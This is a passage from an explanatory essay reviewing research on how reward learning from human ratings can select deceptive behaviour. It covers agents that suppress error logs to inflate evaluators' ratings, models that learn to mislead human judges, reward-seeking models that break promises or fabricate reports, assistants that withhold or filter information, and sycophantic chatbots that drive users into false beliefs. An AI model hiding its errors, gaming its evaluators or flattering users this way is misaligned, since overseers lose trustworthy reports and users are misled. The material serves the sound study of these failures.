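If the agent that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best agent but is in fact worse, the right side of the identity is larger for the selected agent. The left side must then be larger too, so the evaluator's overestimates are larger or her underestimates are smaller. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better by increasing the evaluator's overestimates, and overjustification when it reduces her underestimates but gets worse results. A PhD student overjustifies, for example, if he spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

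In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The return is 1 for the driver alone, 11 if CUDA also installs, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and a hidden failure is slightly worse for the user, at −5. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure, so she estimates the return at −2.

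| Agent's policy | Average true return | Average estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors because the evaluator, though already suspicious of a silent log, rates it above a visible failure. Hiding errors would stop being an advantage only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

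More suspicion can make RLHF select the wrong behavior. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure rates stopping at −4.4. An attempt with full logging averages −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt, even though stopping is better for her.

In a second example, RLHF fails to select the best behavior however suspicious the evaluator is. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics library. Success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, and the chance of success is again 50%. The normal command reports only errors, while a "verbose" option also reports success, in a long message that subtracts 1 because the evaluator has to read it. The normal command is best, with an average gain of 2. But an agent that does nothing produces the same silent log as a successful installation,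 without the risk of a visible error. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, RLHF selects the agent that does nothing. If she thinks the chance is lower, it selects the verbose option.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The agent switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted, and the NumPy predictions held in all but four settings. They also constructed cases in which the best policy is overrated and a poor one is underrated, so overrating alone doesn't show that training has selected the wrong agent.

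### Why an evaluator who knows the policy is right on average

These failures require the evaluator's belief to differ from the agent's actual behavior. Suppose instead that she knows the agent's policy and how often each action succeeds. Sort all the runs that the policy would produce into piles, one for each log. Her estimate for a log is now the true average return of the runs in its pile. Multiplying each estimate by the pile's share of all runs and adding up the results counts every run once, with its correct weight:

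sum over logs of P(log) × [sum over runs of P(run | log) × return] = sum over runs of P(run) × return

This is the argument for Bayes plausibility again, with returns in place of probabilities.

This evaluator can't overrate any policy on average, so the policy that looks best to her is the best one. Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. They also point out that she wouldn't need any observations to give correct feedback, because anyone who knows the policy can work out its average return.

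Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, weaken the requirement. A person can also form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time, from a calibrated prior over policies. If the policy changes between rounds, it is enough to know the starting policy and the rule that updates it. Even this weaker requirement is hard for an evaluator in RLHF to meet. Training selects policies for high ratings, so a prior based on untrained agents will give too little weight to policies that exploit her.

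### A clean log that changes its meaning

A simple count shows the effect of a fixed belief. Before training, an agent does 180 jobs and succeeds at 90. Every success produces a clean log. Of the 90 failures, 80 produce an error message and 10 go unnoticed, so they also produce clean logs. From the 100 clean logs and 80 errors, the evaluator correctly learns that a clean log means a 90% chance of success and an error means failure. Her average rating is (100 × 90% + 80 × 0%) ÷ 180, or 50%, the true success rate.

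Training then teaches the agent to hide every error. It still succeeds at 90 of the 180 jobs, but all 180 logs are clean. An evaluator with the old belief gives every job a 90% chance of success, which is 40 percentage points too high, while one who knows the new policy gives every job 50%.

| Evaluator | Rating of a clean log | Average rating | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 0.05 |
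| After training, with the old belief | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| After training, knowing the policy | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The last evaluator has a correct average, but the log now gives her almost none of the information it used to. Before training, she could use it to pick out 100 jobs of which 90 had succeeded. Now her picks would be hardly better than random, and her ratings no longer give the agent a reason to prefer a success to a hidden failure.

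An evaluator with the old belief gives an average rating 4 points higher for each additional tenth of the error messages that the agent hides, even though the work is no better.

The agent may still learn to hide errors even if she keeps her beliefs up to date. Suppose it hides 40 of the 80 errors and she knows this. Of the 140 clean logs, 90 come from successful jobs, so she rates each clean log at 64%, and her average rating across all jobs is still 50%. But she rates a failed job at 64% if the agent hides the error and 0% if it doesn't. An algorithm that reinforces higher-rated runs will therefore keep reinforcing concealment until every log is clean, even though her average rating is correct in every round. To remove this incentive, she would have to compare the average ratings of whole policies, or penalize hiding where she can detect it.

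### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A developer could also leave the evaluator as she is and correct how the learning algorithm interprets her choices. If the algorithm is built to account for her treating a silent log as a mixture of two possible runs, it can search for returns that would explain her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF selected the wrong policy. The corrected version selected the right one in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

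The correction can fail because her choices may not contain the missing information. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a huge value to success with suppressed errors, and a correspondingly low one to ordinary success, fits all her choices and trains the agent to hide errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, and for cases like it, Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. But someone still has to find out what she believes, and people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system.

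For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler change of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. In ordinary RLHF, as Lang and colleagues model it, the reward model reads the full record of each run. When the evaluator misses a hidden error and rates the run highly, the reward model learns to rate such runs highly. A reward model trained on the visible logs could learn that errors are bad and might then apply this to the full record. The paper presents this generalization as a theoretical possibility.

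### An assistant with the user's own goals

The agents discussed so far hid information to get better ratings. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the user would ever hide information from her. In their model, called an assistance game, the assistant and the user receive the same reward, but only the user knows what she values. The assistant's action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given her strictly more information.

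An assistant that shares the user's goal can have reason to reveal its errors. In one example, logging is off by default and an installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains her 1 if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it didn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gets her 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that when both sides act optimally, an assistant that knows nothing the user doesn't know never needs to interfere with what she sees.

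An assistant with private information may need to hide things from the user. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can assume the shortened list is complete and still choose a version that works.

Whether she has lost information here depends on whether she knows the assistant's policy. If she knows only that some versions are missing, she would have learned more from the full list. If she knows the policy, she can work out from the short list which versions are compatible, and she could not have done so from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that optimal play never requires interference when interference is judged this way, by the whole policy. Interfering with single observations also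 becomes unnecessary if the assistant can explain itself freely, but they note that explanations take time and users may not understand them.

These results assume that the user chooses optimally, which can include using her choices as signals to the assistant. A user who simply picks what she likes best at each step gives the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose she is choosing between two computers of the same type, and the assistant makes them look like different types. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant uses this later in a decision worth ten times as much to her. She is better off by her own preferences, although she acted on a false description and didn't know why she was seeing it. The assistant wouldn't need the trick if she could state her preference.

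Noisy choice provides a third reason, even if the user's beliefs are calibrated and the assistant knows nothing she doesn't. She must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better, so its average value is 4. An optimal user gets 4 on average from either document. A noisy user follows the formula for comparing logs, here with β = 1, and makes more mistakes when the difference is small:

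- With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 and 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.862.
- With the summary, she picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.928.

The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. This depends on a peculiar feature of the noise model: a user who knows for certain which setting is better still chooses the worse one a quarter of the time if little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues also explain the result by saying that a long manual is harder to read, but the calculation does not model reading.

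More noise does not always strengthen the case for withholding. At β = 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because a noisier user benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. The pattern is different in their simulation of a user choosing among five products, where the assistant can hide products but not recommend one. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five and so made the choice for her. As her choices became more accurate, hiding products did more harm, because it kept her from using what she knew about them. A test that used only one of these set-ups could mislead a researcher about how human error affects an assistant's incentive to withhold.

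### Experiments with misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment with human evaluators, found that RLHF raised their approval of a model's answers by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers as correct. This pattern would appear if evaluators had a fixed belief about what a good answer looks like, but also if the answers had become harder to check. The approval figures can't separate these two explanations.

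*RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict how an AI system's advice will turn out, and simulates later consequences so that they can give feedback with hindsight. It distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues studied earlier, where the value of a run is settled by the end of the interaction. Even a user who reads a complete and accurate log could give a high rating to advice she later regrets.

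Other experiments study the agent's beliefs about the evaluator, which Lang and colleagues' model leaves out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. Some versions believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. The belief made only a small difference in a version from early in training. The same contrast appeared in a second task, which measured how often the model fabricated reports. The paper suggests that the later model may be more generally willing to compromise honesty when it expects a reward for doing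 so. If so, what such an agent reports depends partly on what it believes the evaluator wants, which makes a clean log even harder to interpret.

Letting the overseer see more of what the agent did can help reduce deception. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor alongside the agent and gave it the agent's full record to read. They report less deception than with the strongest alternative they tested, even when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent.

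## A sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to validate what the user says. Like the hidden errors in the previous section, it can come from training on people's ratings. But a sycophantic chatbot also responds to what the user already believes. A user who voices a suspicion gets support for it, becomes more suspicious, and voices it more often.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop to see whether it could explain "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. The paper describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The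 Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. To test whether delusional spiraling requires bad reasoning, Chandra and colleagues made their simulated user a perfect Bayesian.

### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure whether a claim, such as "vaccines are dangerous", is true or false. The claim is false in all the simulations. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
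2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each fact supports the false claim with probability 2/5 and the truth with probability 3/5. If the claim were true, these probabilities would be reversed.
3. The bot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot chooses its report by one of two rules. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, true or not. The sycophancy level is the probability that the bot uses the sycophantic rule in a given round. The sycophantic rule can support either side of the question, depending on the user's opinion. If she says that vaccines are safe, the bot chooses the report that will most strengthen her belief that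 they are.

The user starts at even odds on the false claim, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy level from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. They counted a conversation as a failure, or "catastrophic delusional spiral", if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false claim. They chose these values arbitrarily, but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. Because they wrote the bot's rules, the model can show how sycophancy affects a user but not whether an AI system would learn to be sycophantic.

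### Made-up evidence and a naive user

The naive user believes that the bot is always impartial, so she treats every report as a true fact picked at random. A report for the false claim multiplies her odds by 3/2, and a report against it multiplies them by 2/3. To reach 99 to 1 from even odds, she has to hear 12 more reports for the claim than against it. (Eleven would bring her to only about 86 to 1.)

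This rarely happens with an impartial bot, because 60% of its reports favor the truth. The chance that reports favoring the falsehood ever lead by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, and the chance within 100 rounds is about 0.7%. Nearly nine in ten users reach 99% confidence in the truth instead.

When the bot is fully sycophantic and can make up facts, the failure rate rises to 50%. Every report then confirms what the user has just said, so the conversation contains no information about vaccines, and she is equally likely to become certain of either answer. The first opinion she expresses only changes the odds, although Chandra and colleagues say that the outcome depends on it. A user who first states the false claim is 60% confident of it after the first reply, so she may well state the opposite next. She ends up convinced of the false claim about three-quarters of the time.

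Chandra and colleagues present their results for other levels as graphs. Since the naive user's odds always move up or down by the same factor, the settings also allow an exact calculation of her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim, if the conversation could go on indefinitely:

| Sycophancy level | Bot that can make up facts | Bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
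| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

A limit of 100 rounds lowers these figures somewhat. For a bot that can make up facts, the same calculation gives 44% at a sycophancy level of 80%. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulation and found 44.5% at that level, counting users who were at 99% confidence after 50 rounds.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate above zero, it misled naive users less often than the sycophantic bot. If all its reports were random, about 23% of users would reach 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the sycophantic bot. A random error in one round doesn't affect the errors in the next, whereas a sycophantic report makes the user more likely to prompt another like it.

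### Selected truths

A company could try to prevent this by making the chatbot retrieve documents and cite its sources. Chandra and colleagues model an ideal version, a factual bot. It reports only facts but can still choose which of the two to mention. It misleads naive users less often, but even at a sycophancy level of 10% the failure rate is significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

The factual bot can report only the facts it finds. Suppose it is fully sycophantic and the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two facts supports her, and the bot reports one that does. In the other 36%, both facts support the truth, so the bot has to report one that contradicts her. If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears evidence for the false claim in only 16% of rounds. A user who is 50% confident in each claim is equally likely to state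 either one, so 40% of the reports she hears favor the false claim, the same as with an impartial bot. The bot begins to mislead her on average only if chance first brings her confidence in the false claim above about 71%, because more than half of the reports then favor that claim.

This difference also affects how much sycophancy it takes to sustain a false belief. When a user is almost certain of the false claim, a bot that can make up facts gives her more support than opposition if its sycophancy level exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. For the factual bot, the threshold is 5/12, or about 42%. Below these levels, the evidence tends to bring her back toward the truth. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements of 50% to 70% sycophancy across a range of leading models, which is above both thresholds.

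### A user who expects flattery

The informed user knows the bot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She begins by treating every sycophancy level from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and the bot together. If the bot agrees with her whichever opinion she states, she concludes that it is probably flattering her and gives its agreement less weight. If it contradicts her, she knows it wasn't making up a fact to please her.

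The user's first update shows the effect. Suppose she states the false claim when she is 50% confident in it. The table gives her confidence after the chatbot's first reply.

| User and bot | If the bot agrees | If the bot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user, either bot | 60% | 40% |
| Informed user, bot that can make up facts | 53% | 40% |
| Informed user, factual bot | 58% | 37% |

Informed users fail far less often than naive ones. The paper's graphs go up to 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But informed users still fail significantly more often with a sycophantic bot than with an impartial one at some levels of sycophancy, from 10% to 50% when the bot can make up facts. At 60% and above, the failure rate declines because such frequent flattery is easy to detect. At levels of 80% or more, random fabrication is about as dangerous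 to informed users as sycophancy, or more so, because random errors don't follow what the user says and so don't give the bot away.

With a factual bot, the informed user's failure rate keeps rising with sycophancy and is significantly above the baseline once sycophancy reaches 20%. The factual bot misleads informed users more often than the bot that can make up facts, the reverse of the result for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than fabricating them. The table suggests another reason: the factual bot's agreement is better evidence, so a user who interprets it correctly should respond to it more strongly.

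### A limit of about 1%

If a Bayesian user's model of the bot is correct, the settings in Chandra and colleagues' paper imply a limit on how often she can fail, though Chandra and colleagues do not derive it. For a user who knows the exact sycophancy level, the limit arises because the likelihood ratio in favor of a false claim averages 1 over all the replies she could get.

Suppose the sycophancy level is 50%, the bot can make up facts, and the user has just stated the false claim. The bot agrees with probability 0.7 and disagrees with probability 0.3. The user knows that agreement would have had probability 0.8 if the claim were true, so it multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7. Disagreement multiplies them by 2/3. The average is:

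0.7 × (0.8 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × (2/3) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

A naive user who got the same replies would multiply her odds by 3/2 when the bot agrees:

0.7 × (3/2) + 0.3 × (2/3) = 1.05 + 0.2 = 1.25

Her odds on the false claim therefore grow by 25% on average in such a round, although the reply may have told her nothing.

For the user with the correct model, this limits her chance of ever becoming 99% confident in the false claim. Because she starts at even odds, her odds at any moment equal the probability of the conversation so far if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Now take all the possible conversations up to the moment when her odds first reach 99 to 1. Each of them is at least 99 times as likely if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. If the claim is true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. If it is false, they therefore add up to at most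 1/99:

chance of ever reaching 99 to 1 on a false claim ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

The statistician Kerridge published a general bound of this kind in 1963. The bound is the user's initial odds divided by the odds at the threshold, and it holds for conversations of any length. The prosecutor's best investigation reaches this bound, which in his case is 3/7 of innocent defendants.

The informed user doesn't know the sycophancy level, so the limit applies to her failure rate averaged over all the levels she considers possible. The rate at a particular level can exceed the limit. For example, it could average 2% over half of the range if it were close to zero over the other half. The simulated rates are consistent with this, since their scale ends at 1.5%. Konigsberg found rates below 0.2% for informed users and a bot that can make up facts, but he counted only users at 99% confidence after 50 rounds,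 which misses those who reached 99% earlier and then changed their minds.

These settings are symmetric between true and false claims, so a user is as likely to become convinced of a true claim as she is to become convinced that a false one is false. With this symmetry, the argument also implies that, averaged over the sycophancy levels users consider possible, at least 99 informed users become 99% sure of the truth for every one who becomes 99% sure of the false claim.

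A bot can therefore have a low failure rate because it is uninformative. A bot that makes up every fact rarely convinces informed users of anything, so they stay near even odds. The factual bot misleads more of them, partly because it gives them enough information to reach firm beliefs. If a test counted only users with false beliefs, the uninformative bot would look safer. To measure the harm that bot does, the test would also have to count users who didn't learn the truth but would have learned it from an impartial bot.

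### How much of the vulnerability comes from a wrong belief

The limit lets us test the title's claim that "even ideal Bayesians" are vulnerable. At a sycophancy level of 50%, the chance of failure is 31% for the naive user with a bot that can make up facts, and at most about 1.5% for the informed user. So roughly 30 percentage points depend on the naive user's belief that the bot is impartial. She is ideal in that she applies Bayes' rule without error, but she gives sycophancy a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, so she will attribute the bot's agreement to chance however often it changes sides with her.

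Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user with the judge in the prosecutor example, who can be influenced even though she knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is not exact, because the judge knows the disclosure rule completely, while the informed user has to estimate the sycophancy level. If the user knew the level, the 1% limit would apply to each level separately. A bot the user knew to be impartial would already mislead her about 0.8% of the time, so sycophancy could add at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

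The limit is higher if people act on less than 99% confidence. If a user would cancel a vaccination appointment once she is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is odds of 4 to 1, the limit is 1/4, or 25%. But even an impartial bot would lead about 20% of users to that confidence in the false claim at some point, because it takes only four more reports for the claim than against it. The added risk from sycophancy is therefore still small, at most about 5 percentage points, for a user who models the bot correctly.

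Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases can be dangerous at scale, and they quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." The arithmetic is right, but if a billion people each had one such conversation with an impartial bot they trusted, about 7 million would also become 99% sure of a false claim at some point. Sycophancy accounts only for the failures beyond that number. However, the limit applies to a single claim, so someone who discusses a hundred separate questions with a chatbot has many more chances to become certain of something false.

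The result for informed users therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Sycophancy can raise the failure rate even for a user who suspects it, but large failure rates require a user who is wrong about the bot. Large failure rates could still be likely in practice, because people may well be wrong about their chatbots.

### Are people closer to the naive or the informed user?

The informed user knows much more than she could learn from a warning label. She knows how often facts support a false claim, how many facts the bot can choose from, and exactly how each kind of bot would pick one. The only thing she doesn't know about the bot is its sycophancy level, which she can estimate from the pattern of its replies without learning the truth about vaccines.

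*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false answers. Participants adjusted their trust to an adviser's record only if they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong in every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This suggests that people can't be relied on to judge an adviser's quality from conversation alone, the way the informed user does. The experiments don't measure how well people detect sycophancy, because the advisers weren't flattering anyone. The number-rule experiment in the next section tests the effect of agreeable evidence more directly.

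Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy may not be enough to protect people from it. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed sycophancy became more skeptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. A Bayesian user can't accept sycophancy in this way, because she has no wish to be agreed with.

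Real chatbots also do things that the simulated bot can't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling one that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions of dollars. They summarized what the user had said in 36.3%. A Bayesian user who recognized a summary as her own words would learn nothing from it, and praise would affect her only as far as she took it to be evidence. The logs come from people who had already been harmed, so we can't tell from them how common such conversations are. *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, an article on the news site The Decoder, likewise treats the frequency of spirals among real users as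 an open question.

### Follow-up models

Several models from 2026 change the user, add other people or let the chatbot's sycophancy change over time. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replace the Bayesian user with an equation for how her log-odds, the logarithm of her odds on the false claim, change over time. In the simplest version, which treats both answers alike, the equation is:

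rate of change of H = aH − r(e^H − e^(−H))

H is the log-odds, so zero means the user is undecided. The first term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes flattery. The second term pulls her back toward indecision, with a strength set by r.

If a is less than 2r, the user returns to indecision. If a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows into a lasting conviction. For example, with r = 0.5 and a = 2, she settles at about 90% confidence in one of the two answers. Unlike a Bayesian user, she can become convinced without any evidence, because agreement changes her belief directly.

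In this model, an informed user is one whose liking for flattery is close to zero. Her resistance is therefore an assumption, whereas the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model has to work out how far to trust the bot. A factual bot can still mislead her by picking evidence that matches her current leaning. This adds a second push in the same direction, and its strength depends on how much weight she gives to cited sources. In both models, selected facts can mislead a user who is wary of flattery, though for different reasons.

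Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a way to detect sycophancy. A user can start several conversations about a question she is undecided on, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot gives her evidence for whichever side she leans toward in each conversation, it may be sycophantic. In the original model, an informed user has to gather the same information slowly, as her opinion happens to vary over a single conversation.

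Konigsberg looks at what happens when the user talks to the chatbot for 50 rounds and then, for ten rounds, to a friend who also starts at even odds. In each round with the friend, the user reports a fact drawn according to her own beliefs, and the friend takes it as honest evidence. When the chatbot is fully sycophantic and can make up facts, the friend's confidence in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower on average than when the chatbot is impartial. If the user is informed, the friend's confidence is still 9.8 points lower, although the user herself has almost no chance of being deluded. Limiting the chatbot to true facts cuts the effect by about 85%.

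Konigsberg explains the result for informed users by saying that their moderate views don't raise suspicion, while a deluded friend's strange claims do. But the listener in the model is never suspicious of anyone. The set-up suggests a simpler explanation. A user who is sure of the truth gives the listener a fact supporting it 60% of the time, while a user who is sure of the false claim gives a fact supporting the truth 40% of the time. After talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot, about half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the false claim, so they average 50%. An informed user is still close to undecided, so she also averages about 50%. In both cases the listener learns less than from someone who had talked to an impartial chatbot. The informed user mostly isn't spreading a false belief, but failing to pass on knowledge because she never gained it.

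*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) connects many users of the log-odds kind in a network, where each is drawn toward her neighbors' views. Without intervention, the network stays in the false belief. Turning a small share of the best-connected users into "teachers", who ignore their neighbors and move steadily toward the truth, can bring the whole network out of it. If the teachers start out mistaken enough, a few who learn quickly do better than many who learn slowly at the same total cost. The model assumes that teachers will learn the truth, so it doesn't show how they would do so if they relied on the same chatbots.

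These models all treat the chatbot's sycophancy as fixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Paul Gallacher in which sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction. According to their summary, this feedback speeds up delusional spiraling, and sycophancy can emerge without being built in. Such a model more closely resembles training a chatbot on users' ratings.

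## A number-rule experiment: the Bayesian prediction tested on people

The models in the previous section describe simulated users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives a similar prediction for a Bayesian user and tests it on 557 people. In the derivation, the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess, which it can do without saying anything false, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

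### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Suppose six users are trying to find out which numbers from 1 to 100 follow a hidden rule. Each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the rule is "multiples of four" and a one-third chance that it is "even numbers". The real rule is "even numbers". A chatbot asks each user to guess the rule. In line with these probabilities, four guess "multiples of four" and two guess "even numbers". The chatbot then gives each user a random number from 1 to 100 that fits her guess.

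The four users who guessed "multiples of four" each receive a multiple of four. On average, one of the two who guessed "even numbers" also does, while the other receives an even number such as 10. All six believe that their number is a random draw from the real rule. The list has 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so any given multiple of four is twice as likely to be drawn under the narrower rule. A user who receives one therefore raises the odds on "multiples of four" from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. The user who receives 10 rules that rule out. Five users now give "multiples of four" a probability of 80% and one gives it 0%, so the average is still 67%.

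After three examples, the four users who guessed "multiples of four" are 94% sure of it. The other two will eventually receive a number that rules it out. In the end, four users are certain of the wrong rule and two of the right one, so the average belief in "multiples of four" is still 67%. If the chatbot had drawn its numbers from the real rule, that average would have dropped to 40% after one example and eventually to zero.

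The result holds for any number of hypotheses. If g is the user's guess and d is the example she receives, the average belief in a hypothesis h afterward is:

sum over d of [sum over g of P(g) × P(d | g)] × P(h | d) = sum over d of P(d) × P(h | d) = P(h)

The sum in the bracket equals P(d), the probability the user gave the example beforehand. The argument is the same as the one for Bayes plausibility, but the outcome is worse for the user. The prosecutor's evidence moves the judge's belief toward the truth on average. Here the average belief stays at the prior whatever the truth is, because the truth doesn't affect which examples the chatbot picks. Each example also turns up exactly as often as the users expected, so they can't tell from the examples that anything is wrong.

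The long-run result is the same if the user draws a guess from her current beliefs in each round and the chatbot follows it. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021), a statistics paper, uses this procedure for inference, where you repeatedly draw a data point from your current predictions and update on it. With ordinary Bayesian predictions, the chance of ending up at a given answer is the probability you gave it at the start.

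The average stays at the prior only if users' guesses are spread in proportion to their beliefs. If all six users named the rule they thought more likely, they would all receive multiples of four and become certain of the wrong rule.

### Three rounds with a chatbot

The experiment adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960 to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the original task, Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them that the sequence followed a hidden rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To work it out, people proposed other sequences, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. They had up to 45 minutes and could continue after guessing the rule incorrectly.

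Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "even numbers" and gave participants three rounds with GPT-5.1-Chat, an OpenAI model. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A sequence like 40-6-22 fits only the real rule and shows that the guess is too narrow. Five groups received different kinds of feedback:

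| Feedback | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chatbot prompted to disconfirm the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Chatbot prompted to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Chatbot prompted to confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random sequences. Among people who never found the correct rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot, so people who rightly became sure of the rule don't account for the rise. Confidence in the same group fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming chatbot.

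The default chatbot wasn't told to confirm anything, yet its results were close to those of the chatbot that was. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons, including that training on people's ratings taught the model to agree, and that the model read a request for help with a rule as a request for examples of that rule. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

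### How much the numbers support

The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that confirming examples prevent discovery is weaker. The most direct test compares the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, whose discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1% don't differ significantly. Random sequences may also help for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. One scattered sequence of even numbers can rule out many narrow guesses at once, while a counterexample aimed at one guess may not rule out the others.

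The claim that the default and confirming chatbots are equivalent also calls for caution, because Batista and Griffiths set the margin for equivalent discovery rates at 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. The data are compatible with the confirming chatbot's discovery rate being anywhere from 3.4 points below the default's to 8.2 points above it.

Drop-out differed between the groups, which could bias any of the comparisons. If struggling participants left one group more often than another, that group would look better at the task than it was. The task was also short, abstract and low-stakes, and Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the mechanism works the same way for deep-seated political or social beliefs.

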